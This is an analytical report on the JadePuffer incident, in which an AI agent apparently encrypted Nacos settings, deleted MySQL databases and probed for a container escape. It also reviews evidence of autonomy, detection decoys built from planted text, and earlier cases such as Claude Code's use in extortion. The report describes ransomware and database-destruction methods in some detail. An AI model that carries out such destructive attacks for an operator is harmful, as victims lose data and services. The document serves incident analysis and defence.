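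Clark interprets this completion marker as an agent signalling that it had finished one task and was ready for the next, unlike a fixed script written by a person. This is weak evidence of an agent, because programmers often have scripts write a file when a step is finished so that a later step can check for it. The file's name also refers only to the clean-up, and Clark does not report that anything read the file afterwards. An agent could have used such a file to track its progress, but it would already have had the same information in the payload's printed output.

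If Morin's estimate of 30 minutes for the database attack includes the escape check, the check took about a quarter of that time. Morin argued that half an hour is long enough for defenders with the right alerts to step in before an attacker destroys everything. The check would have given them a good opportunity to do so, because a database has no ordinary reason to read the Docker socket. In Clark's account, the agent had not encrypted or deleted any of the victim's data at that point.

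## The encryption, the ransom note and the deleted databases

After the escape check, the agent turned to the data inside MySQL. Clark publishes the short program it used, which encrypted the Nacos settings, deleted the originals and wrote a ransom note.

### How the agent encrypted the settings

Nacos keeps its current settings in one table and earlier versions of them in another, which administrators can use to undo a bad change. The program copied every current setting into a new table, leaving the labels that identify each setting as ordinary text and encrypting the contents with MySQL's built-in encryption function. It then deleted both original tables.

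The program deleted the earlier versions without encrypting them first, so no key could restore them. Because the labels stayed readable, the victim could see which 1,342 settings the agent had encrypted, but not what they contained.

Ransomware is usually a separate program that encrypts files on the victim's machine. Here the attacker used the root account to make MySQL encrypt the data itself, so a virus scanner on the database server would have had no malicious program to find. Software that monitors database commands would have had a better chance of detecting the attack, because few applications copy a whole table through an encryption function and then delete the original.

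If MySQL had rejected the copying command, the program would have stopped with an error before it deleted anything. But the program did not check that the key could decrypt the new table, and MySQL has no command to undo a table's deletion.

### Why nobody can guess the key

The program made its key by joining two random identifiers and writing the result as text. Python builds each identifier from 122 random bits, which come from the operating system's secure random number generator. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The key contained no word, date or other pattern that would make it easier to guess.

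MySQL probably used only part of this randomness. Its built-in function uses AES, the most common encryption standard. The default key length is 128 bits, according to Oracle's *MySQL 8.0 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.0*. MySQL folds longer keys down to that length, and because this key consisted of ordinary letters, digits and symbols, some of the resulting bits were predictable. The victim still could not have guessed the key. Even with only 100 unpredictable bits, a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. No published attack on AES offers a practical shortcut.

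The ransom note claimed a stronger version, AES-256, which uses a 256-bit key. Clark points out that this is probably wrong, because MySQL uses the 128-bit version unless somebody has reconfigured the server. According to Oracle's manual, every AES mode in MySQL except the simplest, ECB, needs an extra starting value, and MySQL reports an error if a program leaves it out. The agent's program left it out, so if the encryption worked, the server was in ECB mode. The claim was true only if an administrator had chosen the 256-bit version of that mode.

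The two identifiers together are 256 bits long, including a few fixed bits, which is the right length for an AES-256 key. The model probably wrote the code for AES-256, on the mistaken assumption that MySQL would adapt to the key's length. The error did not help the victim, because a random 128-bit key is also infeasible to guess.

But ECB encrypts each 16-byte piece of text separately, a well-known weakness that makes identical pieces look identical after encryption. A victim with an old copy of the settings could compare it with the encrypted table and probably work out which settings had changed since. The victim might also be able to read a piece of a changed setting if the same piece appeared in the old copy, but a new password would stay hidden. Clark does not discuss this possibility, which follows from how ECB works.

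### Whether the key is really lost

Clark says the program displayed the key once and did not store or transmit it, so the victim could not recover the settings even by paying. A comment beside the relevant line in the published code makes the same point, but it is unclear whether the agent or Sysdig wrote it. Although the program did not save the key to a file or send it to a separate server, the key may have survived elsewhere.

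The first is the agent's log. If the agent received the encryption program's output, as it had received the MinIO access key, then the encryption key was part of the text given to the language model. Software that runs agents often logs this text, and a company that hosts the model may also keep a copy. The operator could have had the key without realising it. This is an inference, since there is no public evidence that the agent received the output or that anyone kept a log.

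Sysdig was recording the Langflow server, so its data may also include the key. If the agent's code did not return its output through Langflow's error messages, the key may have gone to a log on that server instead. Clark does not say whether anyone looked for the key in Sysdig's data.

The key might also be recoverable from the victim's own server. The program included the key in the command it sent to MySQL, so the key crossed the network. Oracle warns that keys supplied this way travel as readable text unless the connection is encrypted, and that they appear in any log that records the command. However, the log that records every command is off by default, according to Oracle's *MySQL 9.6 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.6*. The victim would need to have turned it on, or been recording network traffic, before the attack. The chance of recovering the key this way is small,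 but it is a reason to preserve the server's logs before rebuilding it.

Nobody can recover the data because the program had no reliable way of keeping the key for the operator. WatchGuard calls the attack "pseudo-ransomware" or a wiper, meaning malware that destroys data for good. That description is reasonable, but WatchGuard is wrong to blame the encryption algorithm, because anyone with the key can reverse AES.

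Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks the missing keys point to an unskilled operator (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). Clark's follow-up report on the operator's second attack gives this some support. It describes ransomware that saved its keys in a form only the operator could unlock, which suggests that failing to save them in June was a mistake. But some criminals who delete data and demand money never intend to return anything, so they have no use for a key.

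### The ransom note

The program left its note in a new table in the Nacos database. The table had one row, with an ID number, a message, a Bitcoin address and a contact address at Proton Mail, an encrypted email service. Earlier ransom campaigns against MySQL servers also left notes in tables, with names such as WARNING, according to Clark, who found no earlier campaign that used this table's name. WatchGuard nevertheless describes this way of delivering a note as rarely seen before, if ever.

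According to the ransom note, the attacker had encrypted all the Nacos settings, along with customer data and personal information. Only the claim about the settings matches the published code. The program encrypted one table, and Clark publishes no payload that encrypts customer records. The agent later tried to delete databases whose names suggest they held such records. Wherever it succeeded, the victim would have needed a copy of the data, because a decryption key can't restore deleted databases.

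The published text includes no sum or deadline. The victim would have had to write to the contact address to learn the price. The note from the July attack also leaves payment instructions to email, so the operator may prefer to work this way. The model may also have left out a sum because nobody had given it one.

Two minutes after writing the note, the agent replaced it with a version that gave the exact number of encrypted settings, 1,342. The first program did not count them, so the agent must have got the number from another payload. An exact figure the victim can check makes the threat more convincing. Clark quotes only the sentence with the number, so it is unclear whether the new version repeated the claim about customer data. Sysdig's figure of 1,342 presumably comes from this note or from output the agent received.

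### Whose Bitcoin address it was

The Bitcoin address in the note is a well-known sample address. It appears across Bitcoin's developer documentation and in the code repository of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, to show what one type of address looks like. It therefore very likely appears many times in language models' training data.

The address is also active. Clark reports 737 confirmed transactions and about 46 bitcoin received over its history. The balance is zero because whoever controls the address immediately moves each deposit elsewhere. Clark gives no dates for these transactions and does not link any of them to this attack, so the 46 bitcoin are not evidence of ransom income.

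Clark offers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger, who would receive any payments. Or the agent may have been given the operator's own wallet address, which happened to match the example. Clark says Sysdig cannot tell which is right without seeing the agent's instructions.

For the second explanation to be true, the operator would have to be the person who controlled the address when it became the documentation's example, or someone who later obtained control of it. That is possible, but very few people could fit the description. People do not normally choose their Bitcoin addresses. For this type, software computes the address from a 160-bit hash of the rules for spending the money, so the chance that a new wallet would produce the example address is about one in 10^48.

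The first explanation does not require such luck. A Bitcoin address includes a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest so that software can catch typing errors. A model that made up an address would almost certainly get the checksum wrong, so the easiest way for it to write a valid address is to repeat one it has memorised. If the operator asked for a ransom note but supplied no wallet, the model could easily have used the most familiar example.

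A third possibility, which Clark does not list, is that a person copied the example into the agent's instructions as a placeholder and forgot to replace it.

By contrast, the operator probably did control the email address, which Clark later found inside the ransomware from the July attack. Clark had at first found no trace of it in threat databases, victim forums or abuse reports, which would be consistent with the model having made it up. The July note contained no Bitcoin address. The operator may have supplied only an email address in June, or may have dropped the Bitcoin address after Clark publicly questioned it on 1 July.

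Clark has also described what a person contributed to the attack. In remarks quoted in HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark mentions the servers behind the operation and the choice of victim, but no wallet. Clark was not giving a complete list, so this is only weak evidence that the operator did not supply a wallet.

The model or a person most likely copied the Bitcoin address from an example. In that case, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger. Scholes writes that the attack had no Bitcoin address for extortion, which is literally wrong but may be true in effect. The operator could still have given a working address to a victim who sent an email. Clark reports no payment and no contact between the victim and the operator.

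### From settings to whole databases

The agent then moved on to the rest of the server. Clark says it escalated from deleting individual rows to deleting entire databases, but publishes code only for the database deletions. The legible parts of the databases' names suggest records of customers, users, invitations and points, perhaps from a loyalty scheme. The list also includes the Nacos 2.3.2 database and what looks like a website's content management system.

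Comments in the code give reasons for these choices. One describes the listed databases as offering a high return on investment, and another justifies deleting one more because it was the largest. Choosing databases this way makes little financial sense unless the attacker has a copy of the data to sell back. The first comment mentions a backup on another server, but Sysdig found no sign of one. Without a copy, the operator could profit only if the victim paid without asking for proof that one existed.

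The agent may have deleted its own ransom note. The note and the encrypted settings were in a database called "nacos", which does not appear in the published part of the list. If the agent deleted that database too, the victim lost the payment instructions along with the encrypted settings. Clark does not say whether this happened.

### The deletion that failed

One deletion failed because of a link between databases. MySQL can enforce such links through foreign keys, rules that tie a record in one table to a record in another. A foreign key can ensure, for example, that every order belongs to an existing customer. MySQL normally does not allow a database to be deleted if tables in other databases have foreign keys pointing to it.

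The agent's next payload turned off foreign key checks, tried the deletion again, and then turned the checks back on. Clark argues that this correction required the agent to understand why the deletion had failed. The agent did pick the relevant setting, since Oracle explains that with the checks off, MySQL deletes a database even if tables elsewhere refer to it. Programmers also turn the checks off as a standard step when reloading a database, so a language model could probably produce that step readily.

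But the correction may not have worked as published. MySQL has a global value for this setting, which each new connection copies, and a separate value for each open connection. The agent changed the global value. According to Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4*, this does not affect existing connections, including the one that made the change. In the published excerpt, the agent seems to change the setting and attempt the deletion over the same connection. If so, the checks would still have been on, and the deletion would have failed again.

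The deletion may have worked anyway. Clark's excerpt may omit a step in which the program reconnected and picked up the new value. Or the agent may already have deleted the databases that contained the links, in which case nothing would have blocked the deletion, regardless of the setting. Clark treats the correction as a success but does not publish the payload's output. The code was written to print a short confirmation after the deletion, so Sysdig may be able to tell from its records whether the command succeeded.

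## What the victim lost

The owner of the production database server lost the use of its Nacos settings, which the agent encrypted, and probably lost several whole databases, which the agent set out to delete. The agent or its operator may also have copied data, but there is no evidence of this.

The encryption is the best documented of these harms. The program wrote the ransom note as its last step, and the agent later updated that note, which suggests that the program finished. In August, Clark said more loosely that the attacker "tried to encrypt the tables", while Morin called the attack "pretty much successful, albeit messy".

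The same program deleted the earlier versions of the settings, so that loss is about equally certain. The extent of the other deletions is much less clear. The published list of databases breaks off partway, at least one deletion failed on the first attempt, and Clark does not give the results of the others. Clark writes in the conclusion that the agent "destroyed a database", but the list includes at least six. Sysdig's records may show how many were deleted, and the victim presumably knows.

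### What happens when Nacos settings disappear

An entry in Nacos is usually a whole settings file rather than a single value, so the 1,342 entries could have contained many thousands of values. Such files typically include database addresses and passwords, switches that turn features on or off, and time limits for requests. They may also include routing rules, which determine the service that handles each request.

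A service normally fetches its configuration file from Nacos when it starts and keeps the values in memory. The agent deleted the settings directly in MySQL, so Nacos had no change to send to running services, and they could probably have kept working for a while with the values they had.

Services would have trouble when they restarted, because they would need to load their settings again. Nacos itself may fail to start if the table that should contain those settings is missing. Restarting Nacos could also cause services to lose track of one another, because it would erase the list of running services, which Nacos keeps mostly in its own memory. Deleting the settings would not erase that list.

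In an invented example, an online shop has separate services for orders, payments and loyalty points. The order service's file in Nacos contains its database password, the rule for sending requests to the points service and a switch for a new checkout page. An attacker deletes the file, and customers keep placing orders. The attacker then deletes the points database, and customers start to see errors. An engineer reasonably responds by restarting all three services. The order service now has no database password, so it stops working even though its database is intact. If the engineer supplies the password by hand, the service may start with the old checkout page and no route to the points service.

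The real agent also attacked the settings before the databases. Clark doesn't describe how the victim's services reacted, so outsiders can't tell whether the organisation went through anything similar.

Losing the earlier versions made the repair harder. Nacos keeps them for 30 days by default, and an administrator can restore one in a few clicks. They would have been the quickest way to recover settings changed in that time, but they would not have covered the others.

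### Why payment could not restore the data

Ransomware victims pay for a decryption key or for the return of a copy of their data. The operator in this case apparently had neither. *AI Used in Ransomware Attack*, an assessment by the Swedish security company Truesec, calls the poor encryption a critical mistake for a serious ransomware operator. Criminals who want to be paid repeatedly need victims to believe that payment works.

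Even if the operator later found the key in the agent's logs, that key might not make every current setting readable. The program copied only each setting's contents and identifying labels. Nacos can optionally encrypt sensitive settings and store the key for each in another column of the table. If the victim used this feature, the program discarded those keys, so these settings would remain unreadable even after the agent's copy was decrypted.

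The encrypted copy may not have survived, because the agent may also have deleted the "nacos" database that contained it. The published part of the deletion list includes "nacos-2.3.2" but not "nacos". An organisation might have both databases because it kept the old one after an upgrade. In that case, the agent may have encrypted the settings in "nacos" and deleted an older set that could have helped the victim rebuild them.

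### Where the victim could have found other copies

Clark calls the settings unrecoverable, meaning that they cannot be decrypted. The victim could therefore restore them only from a backup outside the databases that the agent attacked, if it had one.

A recent backup, stored on a separate system where the database server's root account could not alter it, would have been the best source for restoring the data. A replica (a second database server that continually copies changes from the first) would have been much less useful, because it normally copies deletions too, often within seconds, unless an administrator has set a delay.

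A backup restores data only as it was when the backup was made. Clark makes this point about AI models in the July follow-up, and it applies to customer records too. An administrator can recover later changes by restoring the last full backup and then replaying MySQL's binary log, a running record of changes to the data, up to the moment before the attack. Recent versions of MySQL keep this log by default, and Clark doesn't report that the agent erased it. But the log is normally on the same server, and a root user can delete it.

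The victim had more places to look for copies of the settings than of the customer data. When Nacos uses a separate MySQL database, it normally keeps a working copy of the settings on its own disk, and the services that use Nacos usually save the last settings they received. Some teams also keep settings with their program code. The victim would have needed to collect these copies before restarting anything, because a service that connects to a working but empty Nacos may discard its saved copy.

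If the encrypted table survived, the victim could have used its readable labels as a checklist of what to rebuild. A specialist might have recovered fragments of the deleted databases from the disk if nothing had overwritten them. Such recovery is slow and unreliable, and the risk of overwriting is a reason to stop using the disk as soon as possible after an attack.

### The claim that the data had been copied

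The only direct suggestion of large-scale theft is the comment in the agent's code about a backup on another server. The comment includes the server's internet address, which Clark found nowhere else in the captured material. Clark calls the comment a "statement of intent", although it describes the backup as finished.

Some of Clark's other descriptions of this server are less careful. The July report's list of addresses for defenders to watch labels it an exfiltration and staging server, meaning a place where attackers collect stolen data. CyberScoop quotes Clark saying that a person had set up "the staging server used for the stolen data". This remark more likely describes what the server was for, since taken literally it would mean that the attacker did steal data and put it there, which would contradict both of Clark's July reports.

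The address proves little. It belongs to a commercial hosting company, so the operator could have rented the server and included its address in the agent's instructions. The model could also have made the address up, since most possible internet addresses belong to somebody. The claim of a backup could have come from the operator or the model, which has probably seen many ransom notes that make the same claim.

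If the agent had copied the databases through the Langflow server, Sysdig would probably have recorded it. The encryption didn't require copying them, because MySQL encrypted the settings on the victim's own server. But the operator could have used the root password to copy everything from another machine, perhaps weeks before the agent arrived.

Large-scale theft is possible but unproven, and smaller disclosures are more likely. The agent had a count of the settings and claimed to have identified the largest database, so its payloads had probably returned such information. It also had an administrator account in Nacos, through which it could have read passwords in the settings. The victim would have been wise to replace all of those passwords, whether or not the agent had read them.

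### Why it matters whether anyone took a copy

With a copy of the data, the operator could have sent the victim a few records as proof and threatened to publish the rest. Backups don't protect against that threat, because an attacker can still publish the stolen copy after the victim restores the data.

Without a copy of the data, the operator had almost no leverage over a victim with good backups. The published text of the ransom note contains no threat to leak data and no mention of a copy. The claim that the operator had a copy appears only in a comment in code that ran on the Langflow server, where the database's owner would not normally have seen it. If the operator really had the data, it is strange that the note didn't mention it.

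A theft could also have changed the victim's legal duties, which depend on where it operates and whose data it held. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the unlawful destruction or loss of personal data is a breach even if nobody copies it. An organisation must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell those people. China's personal information law covers loss as well as leaks.

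Under many US state laws, whether a company must notify people depends on whether someone acquired their personal information without permission or, in some states, merely accessed it. Under such a law, a company whose customer table was deleted might not have to notify anyone unless the attacker had also copied the table. Sysdig did not monitor the database server, so the victim could not have relied on Sysdig's lack of evidence of copying and would have needed its own network and database logs.

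Notifying customers can also be harder because their contact details may have been in the databases that the agent deleted. European law allows a public announcement instead where contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.

### What remains undisclosed

Nearly two months after the attack, Clark and Morin discussed it at length on the Microsoft podcast but did not identify the victim or disclose its costs or the state of its recovery. The table lists the main gaps and the closest public information on each.

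| Undisclosed fact | Closest public information |
|---|---|
| Identity | The database names suggest an organisation with customer accounts and perhaps a loyalty scheme. |
| Country | Nacos is common in systems built on Alibaba's technology, but organisations outside China use it too. |
| Downtime | Morin's figure of about 30 minutes is the length of the database attack, not of any outage. |
| Cost | Clark's estimates of $75,000 to $500,000 are for rebuilding an AI model, not this database. |
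| Backups | Clark and Morin do not say whether the victim had any. |
| Payment | Transactions at the Bitcoin address are public, but Clark gives no dates for them. The operator could also have supplied a different address by email. |
| Notification | Clark does not say whether Sysdig warned the victim, or whether the victim informed customers or a regulator. |
| Police report | Clark and Morin do not mention one. |

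The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident database with an entry on the attack. *JADEPUFFER* lists economic or property harm to a business and describes the encryption and destruction as irreversible. The entry does not independently confirm the damage, because it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and its description of the damage is ultimately based on Sysdig's account. It contains no information from the victim, and the page carries a notice that the entry should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

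## What the AI agent did and what a person did

Clark's July report gives four lines of evidence that a language model ran the attack: comments in the code, fast and targeted corrections, a reaction to text Sysdig planted, and the odd Bitcoin address in the ransom note. Sysdig could not see the operator's computer, so all four come from the payloads and what they did.

AI could also have played a smaller part. Someone could have asked a model to write a long script before the attack and then run it. Or a person could have worked with an AI coding assistant throughout the attack, passing it the server's replies and sending the assistant's code back to the server. In both cases, a model would have written the code but would not have been running the attack.

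### Comments in the code

Clark describes the payloads as full of plain-language comments that explain the purpose of each step and the choice of databases to delete. Clark argues that people rarely annotate a few lines of code they will run only once, but language models do so by default.

The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but not that the model directed the attack, because a coding assistant adds the same kind of comments when a person asks it for a script.

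The comment that names the largest database is more useful, because its author must have known what was on that server, and a general-purpose script written before the attack would not have included the name. But a person could have shown an assistant the list of databases, and the operator could have had that list from earlier access to the server.

### The pace of the corrections

The agent sent a corrected program 31 seconds after the failed Nacos login. On the podcast with Clark, Morin said that a person could not even work out the problem in that time, let alone type 15 lines of code. Morin is surely right about the typing, but a person with an AI assistant would not have to type the code.

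With a chatbot in a browser, that person would have to copy the server's reply, paste it in, wait for an answer, copy the new code, encode it and send it, all twice in 31 seconds. A practised person might manage that once, but it is hard to believe that anyone kept it up for more than 600 payloads. At the Nacos exchange's average pace of one step every 13.5 seconds, 600 payloads would take two and a quarter hours without a break.

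However, many coding assistants run commands themselves but first ask the user for approval. An agent whose user approved each command within seconds would leave the same traces on the Langflow server as an agent working alone. Clark writes that the corrected program came "without human intervention", which is likely, but Sysdig had no way of observing this. The difference may not matter much, since a person who approves everything that quickly is making few of the decisions.

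The gaps in the Nacos exchange run from 11 to 19 seconds, too long for a script written in advance, which would normally start its next attempt in a fraction of a second. A language model could plausibly need that long to read a reply and write a short program. Clark said on the podcast that these models are "kind of slow in some ways". A script's author can add pauses to avoid attention, but this attacker was already conspicuous.

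The agent also responded differently to each failure. It switched to reading XML when MinIO replied in XML, gave up on the forged Nacos token when the server turned out to have its own key, and changed a foreign key setting when a deletion failed. A script could handle all of these problems only if its author had foreseen them. As published, the foreign key correction changes the right setting but may do so in a way that doesn't work, which fits a model better than a tested script.

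Clark also mentioned the number of payloads on the podcast, but called it indirect evidence. Ordinary attack scripts send far more than 600 requests, so the number counts as evidence only because Clark describes the payloads as distinct programs with a purpose. Clark's July report gives exact times only for the Nacos exchange, so readers can't check how fast the other corrections were.

### The planted text

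The reaction to planted text is the best evidence that the attack was not scripted. Clark explained on the podcast that Sysdig hides the location of a file or page in paragraphs of ordinary sentences, some of which may be in rare languages. It then encodes the paragraphs and leaves them for an intruder to find. If the intruder goes to the right location, somebody or something has decoded the paragraph, understood it and worked out where to look.

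In an invented example, a server holds an encoded paragraph in Icelandic about an office move. One sentence places the old reports in a folder named after the street where the company began, and another gives that street as Mill Lane. A program that searches for web addresses would find nothing, but a language model could combine the two sentences and request a folder called "mill-lane", and the server would record the request.

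Clark said that Sysdig did not invent the idea. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a paper on identifying the AI behind an attack, credits two teams with introducing decoys for AI attackers in late 2024. Those decoys used prompt injection, hidden commands that make an attacking model reveal or sabotage itself. Developers increasingly train their models to resist such commands. Clark was reluctant to call Sysdig's method prompt injection, and it seems to work more like a clue than a command. An agent looking for secrets has reason to follow a clue without being told to, so this training may not protect it.

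A patient person could pass the same test, especially by pasting the paragraph into a chatbot. The time between reading the text and visiting the location would help to show whether a person or an AI agent did it, but Clark has not published it. The July report also leaves out the text and the action that followed. Secrecy is reasonable because attackers could avoid a trap they had read about, but outsiders cannot check this part of the case.

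Clark adds that the behaviour recurred in sessions weeks apart. This suggests that a model was routinely reading the server's output, though a single session could have been a curious person using a chatbot.

The planted text was presumably on the Langflow server, since Sysdig did not control the database server, so it is only indirect evidence about the attack on the database. But the agent sent the database payloads by the same route, and the Nacos corrections come from the database attack.

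The fourth line of evidence, the Bitcoin address, adds little. Clark labels it "unresolved" in the heading, and a model that was only helping a person could just as easily have copied the address from its training data. When Clark restated the case for autonomy on 20 July, the three signals listed did not include the address.

There is a strong case that a model was reading the replies and writing the next step during the attack, which a script written in advance could not do. A person may still have been watching, approving steps, or occasionally giving a new instruction.

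### Which model it was

Sysdig has not named the model. The AI keys that the agent searched for don't identify it, since Clark's follow-up report treats them as loot.

The payloads may contain enough to identify the model. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that require an attacker to write something, such as a note explaining a change, before they release any credentials. The decoys also prompt the agent to name its model. Models differ in their wording, in how they organise a note and in the details they include, so the method used the name when it was credible and the writing when it was not. It identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. Agents instructed to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing.

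The paper also describes Trace, an earlier method that uses only the commands an agent runs on a decoy. Trace identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but its developers tested it on just seven models in one scenario.

Sysdig has hundreds of payloads that contain comments, so someone could try a similar comparison. Short comments may reveal less about the model than the notes required by the decoys. A method that chooses among known candidates can also mislabel a model not on its list, including one that the operator has modified.

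Attackers sometimes make it easier to identify the AI they used. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which the attacker accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, used them to identify a DeepSeek model and the agent software used with it, Hermes Agent.

The model's name would be most useful to the company hosting it, if there was one, because that company might have the operator's account details and the instructions that Sysdig could not see. If the operator ran a downloadable model on a private machine, such records would exist only on that machine.

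### What the person contributed

On 6 July 2026, CyberScoop published an interview in which Clark said that "a human still set up and pointed the operation". Clark said this person also provided the command server and the staging server, and chose the victim. According to the article, a person also obtained the root password.

In the same interview, Clark still said that the model's own decisions had driven the attack "end-to-end". Both statements can be true if the person chose the target and supplied the means, and the model chose the steps.

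Clark did not explain how Sysdig knows what the person did. Sysdig probably inferred it from the rented servers and the unexplained root password. The operator may have told the model to carry out a ransomware attack on this database, or may have told it only to make money and left it to come up with the encryption and the ransom note.

It is also unclear who picked the Langflow server. Clark's remark about choosing a victim probably refers to the database's owner. The operator, a scanning program or the agent could have found the server.

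McCann (2026), in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, reported the clarification a day later and concluded that "fully autonomous ransomware remains out of reach for now". This doesn't follow, because the fact that the operator chose the victim in this case is not evidence that an agent could not have done so.

Later that month, Unit 42 published a case in which an agent did choose what to attack. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a summary by RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, says the operator sent one instruction over the messaging app Telegram. The agent gave up on some Langflow servers because it expected few to be exploitable. It then compared how widely people used ten families of software, searched for popular new attack code and settled on n8n, a tool for automating tasks.

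The press had meanwhile described JadePuffer in terms that suggested little human involvement. The Next Web's headline of 3 July described the attack as running "from start to finish, with no human at the keyboard". Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, used nearly the same phrase on the day of the CyberScoop interview. The phrase fairly describes Clark's claim if it means that nobody was typing the commands, and Clark used similar words to CyberScoop.

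"Solo" is harder to defend, and so is the claim that nobody directed the attack. On 17 July, eleven days after the clarification, Insurance Journal's *The AI Ransomware That Couldn’t Get Paid* (2026) still described an attack "without a single human directing it". By the end of August, the security company NCC Group had described the division of labour correctly. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports NCC Group's view that people chose the target and set up the infrastructure, and that the AI could then do much of the rest.

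### Earlier attacks and the word "first"

Criminals were using automated attacks to extort database owners years before JadePuffer. *All your (data)base are belong to us* (van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines attackers who scan the internet for databases with weak passwords or none, log in, delete the contents and leave a ransom note, often in a new table. It identifies 60,427 compromised servers in three years of data from a scanning service and attributes them to 32 groups.

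The researchers put five MySQL decoys online in 2024, with the root password left blank, to watch such attacks directly. The first attack came after 14 hours on average. Two groups attacked all five machines and returned repeatedly in a pattern that suggested automation. One group copied the first ten rows of each table, deleted every database and shut the server down. The other copied nothing, so neither group could have returned all the data to a victim who paid.

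The results of the older attacks look much like those of the JadePuffer attack, apart from the encryption. Each group ran its own fixed sequence of commands, so consistently that the researchers used the sequences to tell the groups apart. JadePuffer's agent instead changed its commands when something failed. The older attacks don't contradict Clark's claim that JadePuffer was a first, because people wrote the scripts used in them.

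A language model had already run ransomware in a laboratory. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Tom's Hardware's *AI powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* quotes their estimate that a complete attack used about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure and price text), or about $0.70 at commercial prices. JadePuffer's agent must have used far more, because 600 payloads averaging only 100 tokens would total 60,000, not counting anything the model read.

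Anthropic reported the closest earlier case in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Claude Code helped to break into networks, chose which data to take and wrote the ransom demands. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it, so this was not ransomware in the usual sense. A person also seems to have been more closely involved than in Clark's account of JadePuffer.

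Calling JadePuffer the "first" therefore depends on defining the category narrowly, as publicly known attacks on real victims in which a model worked out the steps from the break-in to the ransom note and which made data unusable. None of the earlier cases meets that definition. If the attack did not have to make data unusable, Anthropic's case would be a strong candidate for the first.

There may also be earlier attacks that nobody recorded or published. The claim on the Microsoft podcast was more cautious than Sysdig's. The show notes for the episode with Clark and Morin call JadePuffer "one of the first documented cases", and the host, Elliot Volkman, said it was one of the first or maybe the first.

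### An unskilled operator

Aaron Walton of Expel objected on 6 July to second-hand reports that used the operator's name for the agent. In remarks quoted by Scholes, Walton warned that overlooking the operator could lead people to blame AI instead of the criminals using it, and to fear attacks in which AI chooses the targets. Unit 42's case shows that this fear had some basis, although a person started that campaign too.

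Walton also saw the lost key as the mark of an amateur, and found the operator's lack of skill reassuring. Clark had already treated the same lack of skill as a reason to worry. If an agent supplies the expertise, an amateur can do what used to take a skilled criminal, and the "skill floor" for ransomware falls to the cost of running the agent.

The attack at least partly supports Clark on the technical side. The agent moved between Langflow, MinIO, MySQL and Nacos without stopping to learn any of them. Clark, who investigates attacks for a living, admitted on the podcast to not being very familiar with MinIO at the time. An operator with such an agent would not need to know that this software exists.

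The most damaging steps were not difficult. Anyone with the root password can delete a MySQL database, and van Liebergen and colleagues documented simple scripts that did this on a large scale. The breadth of the agent's work mattered more on the Langflow server, but nothing it found there is known to have given it access to the database.

There is even less evidence that an agent can replace a criminal's business sense. Morin said on the podcast that ransomware used to require both technical skill and the ability to persuade a victim to pay, and that now "all you need is an LLM". In June, the agent lost the key, probably gave a stranger's Bitcoin address and may have deleted its own note. By contrast, Van Liebergen and colleagues traced payments worth about $498,000 to earlier database extortion groups, nearly all of it to one group.

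### Agent, person or unknown

The table shows who did what at each stage, as far as the public evidence indicates. "Agent" means that a model appears to have written and sent the code, whether or not a person was watching.

| Stage | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Person | Clark told CyberScoop so. |
| Setting up the attack servers | Person | Clark told CyberScoop so. |
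| Deciding on ransomware as the goal | Unknown | Nobody outside the operation has seen the agent's instructions. |
| Choosing the Langflow server | Unknown | Clark does not say who found it. |
| Breaking in to the Langflow server | Agent | Every payload came in through the Langflow flaw, though a person may have tried it first. |
| Searching for secrets and opening MinIO | Agent | The code changed to suit MinIO's reply. |
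| Installing the half-hourly beacon | Agent | It was among the captured code, but the address it contacted was the operator's. |
| Obtaining the database's root password | Probably a person | Sysdig did not see the agent find it, and CyberScoop reports an earlier compromise. |
| Creating the Nacos administrator account | Agent | The timed corrections are the best evidence for any single stage. |
| Looking for a way out of MySQL | Agent | Several rounds of probes followed one another over about eight minutes. |
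| Encrypting the settings and deleting databases | Agent | The comments and corrections point to a model, but the operator may have ordered the destruction. |
| Writing the ransom note | Agent | The email address probably came from the operator, and the source of the Bitcoin address is unknown. |
| Negotiating with the victim | Unknown | Clark reports no contact between the victim and the operator. |

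## The second attack on the same Langflow server

The operator returned to the Langflow server in July 2026, got in through the same unpatched flaw and brought a finished ransomware program called ENCFORGE. During the June attack, the agent had written encryption code on the spot and used it on a table in a remote database. ENCFORGE is a compiled program that encrypts files on the machine where it runs. It looks for about 180 file types, including AI models, the data used to train them and the indexes that AI applications search.

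Clark described the attack on 20 July but did not make its date clear. The sentence about the operator's return mentions 3 July, which could be the day of the return or a mistaken date for Sysdig's first report. Sysdig's detection rule for ENCFORGE is dated 15 July, so the operator returned within two weeks of the first report. ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, gives the interval as three weeks in *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, which is closer to the time between Sysdig's two reports.

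### The link to the first attack

ENCFORGE's ransom note contains the same Proton Mail address as the June note, which Clark calls the strongest link between the attacks. The address alone is not conclusive, because Clark had published it in the first report and anyone could have copied it. But a copycat would have gained little, since the victims' replies would have gone to someone else's inbox.

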